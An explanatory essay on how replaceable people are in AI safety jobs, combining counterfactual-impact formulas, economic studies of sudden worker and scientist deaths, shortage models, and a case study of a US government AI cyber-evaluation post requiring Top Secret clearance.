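# Scarce credentials and the replaceability of people in AI safety jobs

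## Replaceability and what a small pool of candidates changes

AI safety is the work of keeping advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. People in the field test new AI systems for dangerous abilities, study how to make the systems behave as their developers intend, write and enforce rules for the companies that build them, and decide which of these efforts to fund. They work in governments, non-profits, universities and AI companies. Many jobs suit a wide range of able people, but some have requirements that few people meet. A government post may require a particular citizenship or a security clearance, which is permission to see classified information, granted after a background investigation. A research organisation may need someone who has led other researchers for years.

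Someone with a scarce credential does not always make a large difference by taking a job that requires it. The difference depends on replaceability, the degree to which the job's results would be the same if someone else, or nobody, held it. A person's counterfactual contribution is what they achieve in the job minus what would have happened there without them. A rare credential should make its holder harder to replace and so raise that contribution, and sometimes it raises it a lot. In other cases the employer works around the shortage or has no job to offer.

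### The surgeon and the unfilled post

The usual example is a surgeon. *Replaceability* (2012), an early blog post on the subject, describes one who performs two life-saving operations a week from the age of 25 to 70, or about 4,000 in a career. If she retires at 47, the 2,000 patients she would still have saved do not die, because other doctors work somewhat more until the hospital finds a replacement. Her contribution is therefore only the number of lives she saves beyond what the replacement would. If she would save 4,400 people over a career and the replacement 4,000, she is responsible for saving 400. If she would save only 3,600, her patients as a group would have done better with the replacement.

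The philosopher William MacAskill gave the argument its academic form. His example, in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill 2013), is Sophie, a charity doctor who saves ten lives a week. Charity jobs are competitive, so someone else would take hers if she didn't, and if that person would save nine lives a week, Sophie's difference is one. MacAskill used this as one of four arguments that a typical graduate does more good by earning a high salary and donating much of it. But for such a graduate, he guessed in the same paper that only half the benefit of the charity job would happen anyway, compared with nine-tenths in Sophie's example.

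80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do good, presented replaceability as one of its key ideas when it started. Its co-founder Benjamin Todd partly retracted this in 2015, in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*. He wrote that the argument shows a person's true impact is smaller than it looks, but not how much smaller. He gave three reasons why the reduction might be modest. The employer may be unable to hire anyone else at the same salary, in which case the person is not replaceable at all. The employer's first choice may be much better than its second. Finally, the person who would otherwise have taken the job can do something useful elsewhere. Todd concluded that the importance of replaceability in a typical case is highly uncertain. A large impact would still be large if replaceability halved it.

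Todd made the correction partly because people had used the argument to excuse harmful jobs ("someone else would do it") and to dismiss valuable ones. He apologised that 80,000 Hours had sometimes oversimplified the idea, and worried that it had put some people off jobs at high-impact organisations, including 80,000 Hours itself.

Todd's point about the unfilled post matters most for scarce credentials, and it was not new when he made it. Ben Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown* describes what he called threshold hiring, in which a firm has no fixed number of positions and hires everyone it can find who meets its standard. His example was the trading firm Jane Street. A person who joins such a firm displaces nobody, and if they stay away, the firm has one fewer employee.

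MacAskill and Todd later asked Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan what mainstream economics implies, and his answer appeared as 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014). He asked how many extra jobs of some type come into being when one more person offers to do that type of work. In the textbook model of a competitive market the number is

$$\frac{e_d}{e_s + e_d}$$

where $e_d$ is how strongly employers' hiring responds to wages and $e_s$ how strongly workers' willingness to do the job responds. If the two are equal, one entrant adds half a job. In banking or consulting, where workers can easily move to other industries, O'Keeffe-O'Donovan put the figure below a half. In the charity sector, where people are attached to the work, he thought it might lie between a half and one. Where a licensing body caps the number of places it is close to zero. For very specialised posts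 he thought the model broke down, because the employer wants more people than it can find. He cited GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities and had openly admitted its trouble finding people who met its criteria. Someone who takes a job there adds close to one whole job.

In his example of a capped profession, an extra applicant to medical school adds no doctors, because the number of places is fixed. But a qualified doctor who stays in practice adds perhaps half a doctor to the total. So someone who already holds a scarce credential is in a different position from someone competing for one of the limited chances to earn it.

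Paul Christiano, replying to Kuhn, doubted that hiring thresholds stay fixed, because employers set them according to who is available. Each person who joins or stays away will eventually shift the threshold a little, so the long-run effect should look more like ordinary supply and demand. This seems right where the threshold is the employer's own judgement of quality. It applies much less where a statute or security rule sets the threshold, because a manager who cannot fill the job has no power to lower it.

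### Calculating the difference

A short formula puts these considerations together. Measure everything in units of what the person would produce in one year in the job. Let $T$ be the number of years they would stay. If they turn the job down, there is some probability $q$ that the post stays unfilled for that whole period (the empty-seat probability). Otherwise a substitute starts after a delay of $d$ years and produces a fraction $s$ of what the person would have produced. The substitute may be another hire, but also a colleague, a contractor, someone on loan from another organisation or an AI system. While the seat is empty, colleagues cover a share $r$ of the work. The contribution is then

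$$T - \big[\,qTr + (1-q)\big(dr + (T-d)s\big)\big]$$

The term $T$ represents what happens if the person takes the job, and the square brackets contain what happens if they do not. With probability $q$, colleagues cover the work for all $T$ years. With probability $1-q$, they cover it for $d$ years and the substitute does it for the remaining $T-d$ years. When $q$ and $d$ are zero, the formula reduces to $T(1-s)$, which describes both the surgeon's case and Sophie's.

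The table compares two invented jobs, each lasting two years. In the large-pool job, the employer will almost certainly find someone else ($q$ = 0.02), within about five weeks ($d$ = 0.1), who is nearly as good ($s$ = 0.9). In the small-pool job, there is a 40% chance that the seat stays empty, and any substitute takes eight months to arrive and does 70% as much. The table gives the contribution as a percentage of the person's own two years of output. The middle rows change only some of the large-pool values.

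| Case | q | d (years) | s | r = 0 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large pool | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 16% | 14% |
| Higher chance of an empty seat | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 49% | 36% |
| Longer delay | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.9 | 41% | 31% |
| Both | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.9 | 64% | 46% |
| Small pool | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.7 | 72% | 54% |

Most of the gap between the large pool and the small one comes from the time the job is vacant. The substitute's lower quality accounts for only the remaining eight points. This is a reason to take $s$ as given and concentrate on $q$, $d$ and $r$, even though the early discussion of surgeons and charity doctors was almost entirely about $s$. The table's values are illustrative, and real ones have to come from evidence such as what happens to a workplace after a specialist dies suddenly.

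The share of the work that colleagues cover usually gets less attention than it deserves. If they can do as much of the work as the substitute would ($r = s$), then $q$ and $d$ drop out of the formula and the contribution falls back to $T(1-s)$. In the small-pool job that is 30%, less than half of what it was, even though the credential is just as rare. $r$ should count only what colleagues add on top of their own work. For example, it would include the patients a surgeon takes on for an absent colleague by staying late, but not those she takes on by cancelling her own operations.

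Replaceability varies a good deal between jobs. Coefficient Giving is a large funder of AI safety work, and its grantmakers investigate projects and decide which to support. Luke Muehlhauser, who works there and posts as lukeprog, writes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026) that with one fewer grantmaker the money usually sits in an account for another year, which puts $r$ near zero. The blogger Scott Alexander was not persuaded. He pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund takes on temporary grantmakers, sometimes including him, who look into a field for a month or two and move millions of dollars. If such people can do the work, somebody outside Coefficient Giving is already covering part of it. Muehlhauser replied that his new staff would spend much of their time working out which projects are missing and finding people to found them, which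 takes far longer than judging applications. On his account, outsiders can judge applications but can do little of the search for missing projects and founders.

The formula covers only the one post, so it leaves out what the displaced candidate does instead. That candidate takes another job, displaces someone there, and so on down a chain. Todd's master's thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012), calls this the Iteration Effect. A full analysis would add up the change at every link. Leaving out the chain will usually make the contribution look somewhat too small, but this matters less when the post would probably have stayed empty, since then there is often no displaced candidate.

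### The next-best job

A person who turns down one job generally takes another, so the gain from choosing the first is what they would contribute there minus what they would contribute in their next-best job. Both contributions are calculated with the same formula.

Suppose someone with a clearance is considering the small-pool job above, where she would contribute 1.44 years' worth of output if colleagues cover none of the work. A year of her work in her next-best job is worth 0.8 times as much. If that job has a large pool of candidates, she would contribute only about 0.26 there, so the net gain from taking the small-pool job is 1.18, or 59% of her two years' output. If her clearance is equally scarce in the other job, she would contribute 1.15 there, and the net gain falls to 0.29, or 14%, even though the small-pool job is just as hard to fill.

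The second version is probably more common. Credentials that take years to earn tend to be useful to more than one employer, and the people who hold them tend to have jobs that already use them. Commenting on Muehlhauser's post as Buhl, a reader who had done some work helping new organisations start said it was hard to find anyone talented enough who "isn't already doing something equally good or better". When an agency hires a cleared engineer away from another agency, the other agency is left with a position that is hard to fill.

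Role specificity, the degree to which a job needs knowledge or standing that is of little use in other jobs, has the opposite effect. Someone whose knowledge is useful in only one post would otherwise do an ordinary job, so the net gain from hiring them is close to their full contribution. Such people are rare because few would spend years learning something that only one employer wants. The net gain is also close to the full contribution for someone who is not using a scarce credential, such as a former official with a current clearance who now works in an unrelated business.

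### When scarcity matters

A rare credential can raise someone's contribution in this way only if the employer has a funded vacancy, the credential is a hard requirement, and few people are eligible.

A person can be hired only if there is a funded vacancy, however rare their skills. A firm that practises threshold hiring always has one, since it will create a job for anyone good enough, but an agency under a hiring freeze does not.

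A hard requirement is a condition that the employer cannot or will not waive, while a preference is one the employer lists in the job notice but will waive for a good candidate. For instance, a US government post evaluating AI systems' cyber abilities requires a current Top Secret clearance, which a hiring manager can't ignore, but managers can often ignore a request for "several years' experience". The two can look identical in a job notice, and even people close to the employer may not be able to tell them apart. Alexander had asked Julian Hazell, another Coefficient Giving grantmaker, why it was so hard to find people for the work, and took his answer to mean that they needed to be fairly senior, perhaps with six or more years of experience. Alexander said that if so, the notices should say it, to spare thousands of people a pointless application. Muehlhauser disagreed with the premise.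 He wrote that some specialist and senior roles did need years of prior work, but that his own team had hired four generalists during or soon after their studies, and all had done well. Hazell said his comment had been confusing and that he did not think grantmakers needed to be senior.

An employer's past hires are better evidence of whether it needs a credential than the wording of the requirement. If it has hired people without the credential before, it will probably do so again when it can't find anyone who has it, which lowers $q$. Recruits can obtain some credentials after accepting the job. Those mostly lengthen the delay, $d$, and have little effect on the chance that the position stays empty permanently.

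The eligible pool is everyone who meets all the requirements and would take the job on the terms offered. One hard requirement can still leave a large pool; for example, hundreds of millions of people are US citizens. The pool shrinks when requirements combine, as when an employer needs a citizen who has a clearance and can reverse-engineer malicious software. The terms can shrink it further. If doubling the salary would bring in ten more candidates, the salary is part of the reason for the shortage, which is why Todd specified that the employer could find no one else *at the same salary*.

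### Many applicants, few eligible

Many job-seekers find this hard to believe. In *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, Nick (2026) observed that every new role on the 80,000 Hours job board seemed to attract hundreds of applicants with excellent credentials, and asked how the field could be short of people. Conor Barnes, who manages the job board, answered that such applicants often lack the particular skills and background knowledge a role needs, and that organisations have limited capacity to manage new staff.

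AI safety jobs can attract many applicants but few eligible ones, because the openings and the applicants may be at different levels. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) counted 69 open roles at eight AI safety organisations in June 2026. Of these, 46% had explicitly senior titles and 6% were open to people early in their careers. The sample is small and covers only publicly advertised posts, but it fits what employers report. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, and attributed very selective hiring to a lack of senior researchers who could supervise juniors. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* also describes a shortage of senior managers and operations leaders.

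Selective employers may also be right to leave a job unfilled when capable people want it. In a 2018 survey of organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, a significant fraction said they would want hundreds of thousands of dollars, and sometimes millions, to make up for losing a recent hire for three years. Yet the success rate for any one application was under 10%. 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* gives an invented example that helps explain this. Three candidates would produce work worth $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 a year, and each would take up $100,000 of a manager's time. The best candidate is then worth $50,000 a year to the organisation, the next $10,000, and the last nothing, although the last produces two-thirds as much as the best. The employer will reject the third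 candidate and may well reject the second. Search, selection and training can also take more than a year, so a failed hiring round wastes a lot of time.

The example also lowers the estimated contribution. Leaving the job empty frees the manager's time, so the formula should subtract the value of that time from the candidate's output, which makes the best candidate's year worth $50,000 rather than $150,000. The survey figures are also weaker evidence than they look. 80,000 Hours thought that respondents had mostly spent a couple of minutes on the question and were quite likely wrong. The question was also about people the organisation had already found and trained, who are worth more to it than a stranger with the same abilities.

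Nick replied to Barnes that an employer with 300 good applicants can hold out for the one who needs no training, which looks like a shortage from outside. When technology companies were truly short of staff during the Covid pandemic, he wrote, they hired people who were not quite ready and trained them. He added that if the real limit is management capacity, the money should go there. He has a point, and it affects estimates of replaceability. If an employer would have been content with its second choice, $q$ is low and the winning candidate is quite replaceable. If the limit is managers, another junior applicant adds almost nothing, while another manager may add a great deal.

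What the employer does after its first choice declines is much better evidence of which of these is going on than the length of the applicant list, which cannot settle the question. Muehlhauser writes that when a strong candidate refuses an offer from Coefficient Giving, it often ends up with one fewer grantmaker, and that its hiring rounds routinely close with fewer hires than planned. He was recruiting when he wrote this and had good reason to make the need sound pressing, but applicants can check whether a round hired fewer people than planned. In 2015, Todd advised asking the employer directly what it would do if it could not hire you.

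## What sudden deaths and past shortages show about replacing specialists

Economists study sudden deaths of employees partly because they show what an employer does without a particular person, which it could otherwise only guess. These deaths also have little to do with how the business is going. People who resign often leave because the firm is in trouble or a rival is growing, which makes it hard to tell what their absence changed.

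### What small firms do after a death

Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024), in *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, used German social security records to study about 34,000 deaths from 1980 to 2007. Each firm had between 3 and 30 full-time employees four years before the death. Everyone who died was under 65, worked full-time and had taken no long sick leave in the previous five years, which rules out most deaths from slow illnesses. The researchers matched each of them to a worker of the same age, sex, education level and pay band, in a firm of the same size where nobody died that year. The two groups of firms were developing in the same way before the deaths, so the deaths probably caused any later difference.

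Some of the matched workers left their jobs anyway, so by the next annual count a death had meant the loss of 0.87 of a worker rather than a whole one. Firms had already made up much of that loss and were on average 0.34 employees short. A year later they were 0.12 short, and after that the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. They hired 0.40 extra people in the first year, 0.23 in the second and 0.08 in the third. Almost nine-tenths of the first year's extra hiring was in the dead person's broad occupational group. The recruits were also older and more experienced than the people these firms would otherwise have hired.

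These figures give a rough value for $d$, the delay before a substitute starts. At the first count, 39% of the lost labour was still missing (0.34 out of 0.87). The deaths were spread over the preceding twelve months, so the position was empty for roughly the same share of the first year after a death. The second year adds around 15% of a year, which brings the average gap to about six and a half months. The earlier table assumed a delay of five weeks for the large-pool job. With a delay of six and a half months, and colleagues covering none of the work, the contribution in that job rises from 16% to 36%.

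The workers who died earned about €32,000 a year and had, on average, about as much education as someone who has completed an apprenticeship. So even ordinary skilled workers seem to take a good while to replace. Headcount probably understates the problem, because a new recruit is not yet a full substitute. Only 72% of new hires stayed for another year, compared with 88% of established staff, so some firms will have had to fill the same job twice.

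### How wages reveal the cost of replacing someone

The remaining full-time employees earned €187 more in the year after a death, an increase of about 0.6%. They were also 0.43 percentage points more likely to stay. Over five years, the extra pay for all the dead worker's colleagues totaled €4,241, or 13% of that worker's annual salary.

If a firm could immediately hire an equally good replacement at the going wage, it would have no reason to pay anyone else more. The pay rises therefore suggest that hiring was costly and that the existing staff had become more valuable. Fewer coworkers left, which is evidence against another explanation, that they wanted more money to keep working in a place that now felt sad or dangerous. Some may also have earned more by moving up into the vacant job. Jäger and colleagues found that moves into better-paid occupations could account for about a third of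 the increase, though their records would miss promotions within an occupation.

To turn the pay rises into a cost, they used a model in which a firm has two ways of getting one more worker. It can raise pay, so that someone who would have left stays, or it can recruit. A firm that wants to keep its costs down will use both until the last worker costs the same either way. This gives

$$w_I - w_m = \frac{\eta}{1+\eta}\,c'$$

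where $w_I$ is the pay of existing staff, $w_m$ is the wage at which the firm can hire newcomers, and $c'$ is the cost of recruiting one more person, including training and the time they take to become useful. The remaining term, $\eta$, measures how strongly staff respond to being paid more than $w_m$ when they decide whether to stay. The deaths make it possible to estimate these numbers, because they show how much more firms paid and how many more people stayed as a result. In the version that Jäger and colleagues prefer, $w_I$ is €31,661, $w_m$ is €15,178 and $\eta$ is 0.382. The cost of replacing one worker is then about €60,000, or 188% of a year's pay.

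Other versions of the estimate range from 65% to 278%. The highest comes from fitting the model to all five years after a death, and the lowest from assuming that part of the extra pay was for longer hours. Even the lowest is far above earlier estimates from surveys of firms, which typically put hiring and training costs at about a month's pay. Those surveys include expenses such as advertisements and training courses but largely miss the time a newcomer takes to learn the job and the extra pay that keeps everyone else from leaving.

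The exact figure is less reliable than the conclusion that replacement is expensive. A starting wage of €15,178 is unrealistic, since new recruits at these firms earned about €27,600. When the researchers put the real wage into the main model, the model implied an impossible level of demand for the firms' products. Assuming customers are more sensitive to price raises the estimate to 440% and puts the starting wage well below zero. A much simpler calculation gives a lower figure. Over five years, firms paid each remaining employee an extra €534 and got 0.022 extra years of work in return, so keeping one person for one more year cost about €24,300, somewhat less than a year's salary.

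The share of the work that colleagues cover, $r$, also depends on whether they worked longer hours. In the version that allows for overtime, higher hourly pay explains only €87 of the €187, and the rest comes from people working more. The lowest estimate of replacement costs therefore also assumes that colleagues cover the most work. The main records contain no detailed data on hours. A smaller sample from 2010 to 2015 shows no average change in hours, but it is too imprecise to rule one out and may miss overtime.

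Managers' deaths had a different effect. The study counts as a manager anyone whose occupation involves complex planning, supervision or quality control. When a manager died, colleagues' pay fell by about €330 in the following year. For colleagues in other occupations it fell by €613, and only the second figure is statistically distinguishable from zero. Both effects were smaller over five years. The remaining staff were probably worth less to the firm without someone to organise their work, so the lack of a pay rise doesn't show that managers are easy to replace. In the formula, this would make $r$ negative, since the manager's own work goes undone and other people's work suffers too. In the small-pool job, an $r$ of −0.1 would raise the contribution from 72% to 78%.

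### Are people harder to replace in thin markets?

If scarcity makes people harder to replace, a death should matter more in places where few others do the same work. In the abstract of an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Jäger and Heining (2022) wrote that replacement costs are larger in such "thin" markets and when skills are specialised. They ranked local labour markets by how common the dead person's occupation was locally compared with the whole country, and called the lower half thin.

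The wage evidence for this is weak. In the 2024 version, colleagues in the same occupational group gained €187 in thin markets and €122 in thick ones. By a rough calculation, the €65 difference is about half its standard error, so it could easily be chance. Averaged over five years, the difference almost disappears (€106 and €94). Defining thinness by industry gives €247 and €218. The largest difference is between sparsely and densely populated labour markets, at €250 and €105, but that could be chance as well. The gain is larger in the thinner market in every comparison, but the comparisons use overlapping sets of deaths, so they are not independent.

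Thin labour markets should matter most for specialised workers. In 2022, Jäger and Heining reported that deaths in specialised occupations explained the difference between thin and thick markets. In the 2024 version, Jäger and colleagues used an occupational measure and found no strong evidence of this.

Their model supports the claim, with estimated replacement costs of 192% of annual pay in thin markets and 87% in thick ones. But these estimates are very uncertain. Even the 80% confidence intervals run from 63% to 899% for thin markets and from 26% to 350% for thick ones. The gap between the two estimates is also partly due to pay rises that were larger in thin markets but, surprisingly, led fewer additional people to stay. This makes the estimated cost of each extra year of work much higher there.

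It is still quite likely that people are harder to replace in thin markets. The study isn't a good test of the very small pools that matter here. A German town with relatively few mechanics may still have dozens of them, and more can move there from the next town. A post that only a handful of people in the country can legally fill has a much thinner market than any in the lower half of this ranking.

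One other comparison bears on why some jobs attract hundreds of applicants and remain hard to fill. After a worker's death, colleagues' pay rose slightly more where unemployment was high (€291) than where it was low (€260). If high unemployment made replacements easier to find, pay should have risen less there. The difference may also be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that a long queue of job-seekers makes a specialist easy to replace. Jäger and colleagues mention models in which high unemployment makes a good match more expensive to find, because the firm has more unsuitable applicants to sort through.

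### From German firms to AI safety jobs

Most AI safety jobs are unlike the ones in this study. Jäger and colleagues excluded government bodies and non-profits, and the social security records do not cover civil servants. Highly paid specialists were rare in the firms that remained. The records do not distinguish between salaries above a cap, which was €66,000 in West Germany in 2011, and the average worker earned less than half the cap.

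A private firm can also raise pay soon after someone dies, but a government team on a fixed pay scale often can't. Citizenship or clearance rules may prevent the team from hiring the best available substitute. Both constraints would make the gap longer than six and a half months.

However, 188% of a year's pay is probably too high an estimate of what an employer loses when a candidate declines an offer. The people who died had been at their firms for about nine years on average. They knew the customers, the equipment and their colleagues' habits, and they died without giving notice or handing over their work. A candidate who declines a job takes none of this knowledge away, and the employer is already recruiting and may have a second choice waiting. The estimate is a better guide for someone thinking of leaving a job they have held for years, although they can give notice.

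The cost also comes only once, while a person's contribution builds up for as long as they stay. Spread over a six-year stay, 188% of annual pay is about 31% a year.

These firms had 14 employees on average, and the effects were strongest in the smallest. A non-profit with 14 researchers has a similar problem when one of them leaves, because there may be nobody else who knows the work, whereas a department of several hundred usually has somebody who does.

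### When star scientists die

Studies of eminent scientists are more relevant to senior research jobs, and they measure output instead of earnings. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) followed 5,267 medical school faculty members who had written papers with at least one of 112 leading life scientists who died suddenly while still active. After the deaths, the coauthors' output, adjusted for journal standing, fell by 5% to 8% compared with similar scientists' output.

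The decline took three or four years to become clear, and the coauthors never recovered. Azoulay and colleagues tested several explanations and found that coauthors who worked on topics similar to the star's lost the most, which suggests that they had lost a source of ideas. The closest and most recent collaborators suffered only slightly more than the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. It should have been much larger if joint projects had simply lost a necessary skill. The stars' connections to the committees that award research grants made no detectable difference, so access to money was probably not the main loss.

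Each star had an average of 47 such coauthors. If each coauthor produced 5% to 8% less, their combined loss equaled the output of two to four coauthors, in addition to the loss of the star's own work. A calculation limited to the star's post would leave out the coauthors' lost output.

Sharing a department seems to have mattered much less than sharing a subject. Fabian Waldinger's *Peer Effects in Science* (2012) studied the Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities. It compared scientists whose departments had lost many colleagues with scientists whose departments had lost few or none, and found no evidence that those who stayed became less productive. This fits an $r$ of about zero, in which the remaining scientists neither suffer from the loss nor make up for it, so the departments lost everything the dismissed scientists would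 have produced.

*Superstar Extinction* followed only people who had worked with the stars, so it may make leading researchers look harder to replace than they are. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) also counted papers by everyone else. It examined 452 deaths, some of them after long illnesses, and used an algorithm that groups articles by topic to define the small fields in which each star had recently worked. After a death, collaborators published 20.7% less in those fields, while other scientists published 8.6% more. Collaborators had previously written only about 11% of the papers, so the total, excluding the star's own work, did not fall. It rose by about 5%, which could be chance.

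Most of the additional papers came from outsiders who had published little or nothing in the field. They worked on its central questions but drew on different and more recent research, and their papers were disproportionately likely to be among the most highly cited.

Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had stayed away because they didn't want to challenge a famous figure. The stars don't seem to have kept them out deliberately. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judge grant applications to the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, and another three edited journals. Newcomers mostly entered fields that had lost an especially accomplished scientist. They also seem to have entered less often where the star's collaborators sat on funding panels or worked together as a close group, although those differences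 are less certain.

A person can therefore look irreplaceable partly because their presence keeps substitutes away. Just after a star dies, nobody can do what she did, because nobody thought it worth trying while she was there. Someone who estimated her contribution then would conclude that it was very large, but others might have entered the field years earlier if she had never led it.

The same thing can happen in an ordinary job. Imagine an engineer who has run all of an organisation's security testing alone for six years. Nobody else has learned the system, because she was always available and good at it. If she leaves, the work stops for months. That disruption is a fair measure of what the organisation loses if she leaves now, but it overstates what the organisation gained by hiring her, because without her it would have had to hire or train someone else at the start. Someone who wants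 to make a large contribution that outlasts their time in the job can reduce the disruption by writing things down and training a successor, even though this makes them easier to replace.

The outsiders' total output stayed the same, so the papers they wrote in the star's field replaced work they would have done elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues are cautious about whether science gained overall, and about applying their results outside the life sciences. American medical schools alone employ more than 200,000 faculty members, so there are always people who can move into a neighbouring subject. AI safety is a much smaller field, so outsiders would have to come mainly from the rest of machine learning, and they might take longer to become useful.

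### How shortages end

Scarcity also attracts substitutes in a more ordinary way, because employers who can't find people raise pay and more people train for the job. But a shortage can last a long time even in a working market if demand keeps growing and pay takes time to catch up, the economists Kenneth Arrow and William Capron argued in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises* (1959), after years of complaints that the United States had too few engineers and scientists.

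A simple version of their model shows why. Let $X$ be the number of unfilled posts, and suppose that demand grows by $g$ posts a year. Employers respond to vacancies by raising pay, at a speed $k$ for each unfilled post. Higher pay then closes the gap from both sides, since employers want $a$ fewer workers and $b$ more people offer to do the work for each 1% increase. The shortage changes each year by

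$$g - k(a+b)X$$

and settles at the level where this is zero, which is $X = g/[k(a+b)]$.

Suppose that demand grows by 70 posts a year, that every 100 vacancies push pay up by 7% a year, and that each 1% rise in pay cuts the shortage by five posts. The shortage then settles at 200 posts, even though employers keep raising pay. If demand stops growing, the shortage halves about every two years.

How quickly a shortage eases depends heavily on the kind of employer. Where a pay scale is fixed, $k$ is close to zero and the shortage can persist. Where a credential takes years to earn, such as ten years of research experience, $b$ is small at first, because higher pay can bring back people who already qualify but cannot immediately produce new ones.

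But supply does respond over time. Jaewoo Ryoo and Sherwin Rosen, in *The Engineering Labor Market* (2004), found that the number of American students choosing engineering was very sensitive to career prospects in the field. Students also seemed to look ahead to some extent, not just react to current salaries. Anyone who starts training because of a widely publicised shortage should therefore expect to graduate alongside many people who started for the same reason.

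The size of this effect is easy to work out for the two jobs in the earlier table. Someone who already has the credential contributes 72% of two years' output in the small-pool job, compared with 16% in the large-pool job. Suppose a newcomer needs three years to earn the credential, and that the 56-point gap between the two jobs halves every two years as others qualify. When the newcomer is ready, the gap is

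$$56 \times 2^{-3/2} \approx 20 \text{ points}$$

and the contribution is about 36%. That is half of what attracted them to the job. If the gap halves every year, they arrive to 23%, and if it takes four years to halve, to 49%. Only if demand grows fast enough to keep the shortage as it was will they find the full 72%.

The newcomer also gives up what they would have contributed during the three years of training. Suppose they could have spent those years in the large-pool job, and that a year's output is equally valuable in both jobs. At 16% a year, they give up 0.48 years' output. Once qualified, they gain 20 percentage points a year over the large-pool job, or 0.40 years' output after two years, so they are still slightly behind when the job ends. If the shortage had lasted, they would have gained 1.12 years' output and come out well ahead. Someone who already holds the credential can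 take the job now and gives up nothing to train for it.

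## A US government cyber-evaluation post that requires a current Top Secret clearance

Unlike most scarce credentials, a security clearance isn't something a person can earn independently. A federal agency, or a company with classified contracts, has to sponsor them for a job that needs one. An employer that requires a clearance at the time of application can therefore hire only people who have already done such work.

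The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small US government unit that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities, has advertised an AI safety post that requires a current Top Secret clearance. The unit belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a research agency in the Department of Commerce. NIST now calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026).

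### What the notice requires

NIST advertised the job in 2026. It was on the centre's cyber team, which measures how well AI models can attack computer systems. The recruit would bring knowledge of how real attackers work, help plan tests around the most serious threats, and brief senior officials on the results.

Applicants needed a current TS/SCI clearance because the work required "immediate access to classified intelligence". They also needed at least a year's experience of offensive cyber work, such as finding flaws in software, writing code that exploits them, or reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). The senior grade required more, including the ability to judge which technical threats matter most to national security. Even highly skilled, self-taught applicants needed a degree in computer science, or another degree with enough computing and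 mathematics, including calculus.

NIST did not formally require experience with AI. It was looking for a cyber specialist who could learn about AI, which makes the pool of candidates much larger than if they had to know both fields already.

TS stands for Top Secret, the highest of the three levels at which the government classifies information (the others are Confidential and Secret). SCI stands for Sensitive Compartmented Information, which mostly concerns intelligence sources and methods. It isn't a fourth level, but someone with a Top Secret clearance still needs separate approval to see it, and that approval covers only the subjects, or compartments, that their work involves.

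Many millions of Americans could probably get a clearance if an employer sponsored them. Far fewer have a current one, because that requires a sponsor and a completed government investigation. The difference must be especially large among AI researchers, since most university and company research is unclassified. Old clearances don't necessarily help. In *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, notes that people who have been away from government for more than five years have to go through initial vetting again.

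The notice lists the clearance as a "selective placement factor", the federal term for a requirement that disqualifies any applicant who doesn't meet it. But NIST chose to attach this requirement to the post, and it could publish a new notice without it if nobody suitable applied.

### Similar jobs without the clearance

NIST's other notices for the centre suggest that it does not routinely require a clearance. All employment there requires US citizenship, but three notices for other teams mention no clearance. One is for the team that assesses the most advanced AI systems and tracks threats to national security, one is for the team that studies the security of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), and one is for someone to test whether biological AI models pose a risk to national security.

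The Technology and Security Policy Center at RAND, a policy research organisation, has also recruited people to evaluate dangerous AI capabilities. Its advertisement listed the ability to obtain a clearance, including US citizenship, as "preferred but not required", but the recruitment website where it appeared labelled the job "Secret". An applicant who read only the label could easily have mistaken the preference for a requirement.

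| Post | Clearance | US citizenship | Main experience required |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, cyber | Current TS/SCI | Required | Offensive cyber work, plus a degree with enough computing or mathematics |
| CAISI, frontier assessment | None stated | Required | Machine learning or software engineering |
| CAISI, agent security | None stated | Required | AI software, machine learning research or cybersecurity |
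| CAISI, biological AI | None stated | Required | Research on biological AI models and knowledge of their security risks |
| RAND, AI evaluations | Ability to obtain one preferred | Preferred | Programming in Python and familiarity with AI systems |

The agent security post accepts any one of three kinds of expertise, while the cyber post requires every item on its list. The biological post may have very few qualified candidates even without a clearance requirement. NIST's examples of suitable experience for its senior grade include having written a widely used benchmark or model, which few people have done in biology.

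NIST seems to have asked for a clearance only where it thought the work needed one, which makes the requirement more credible. But it was willing to let people without clearances evaluate biological AI for national security purposes, so it might be able to reorganise the cyber work to allow this too.

### Direct-hire authority and the "severe shortage"

All four CAISI notices use direct-hire authority, which lets a federal agency hire without scoring and ranking applicants or giving preference to military veterans. The agency refers everyone who meets the minimum requirements directly to the hiring official. Displaced federal employees can still get priority if they are well qualified, which could matter after a round of government layoffs.

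NIST justifies using this authority by saying that it has "a severe shortage of candidates" in the occupations concerned. The notices that require no clearance contain the same statement word for word, so it can't measure how hard this particular vacancy is to fill. An agency also has a reason to report a shortage, because doing so lets it hire faster.

Direct-hire authority shortens the delay before a substitute starts ($d$), but it doesn't waive the degree, experience or clearance requirements, so it doesn't enlarge the pool. It may slightly reduce the empty-seat probability ($q$), since good candidates are less likely to take another job while they wait.

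### How many people could take the job?

One can estimate the eligible pool by starting with the number of people who hold a Top Secret clearance and subtracting those who fail any other requirement, but even the starting number is hard to establish. GAO checked 28 official statistics on the number of people with clearances and found that 14 were inaccurate and another 10 incomplete.

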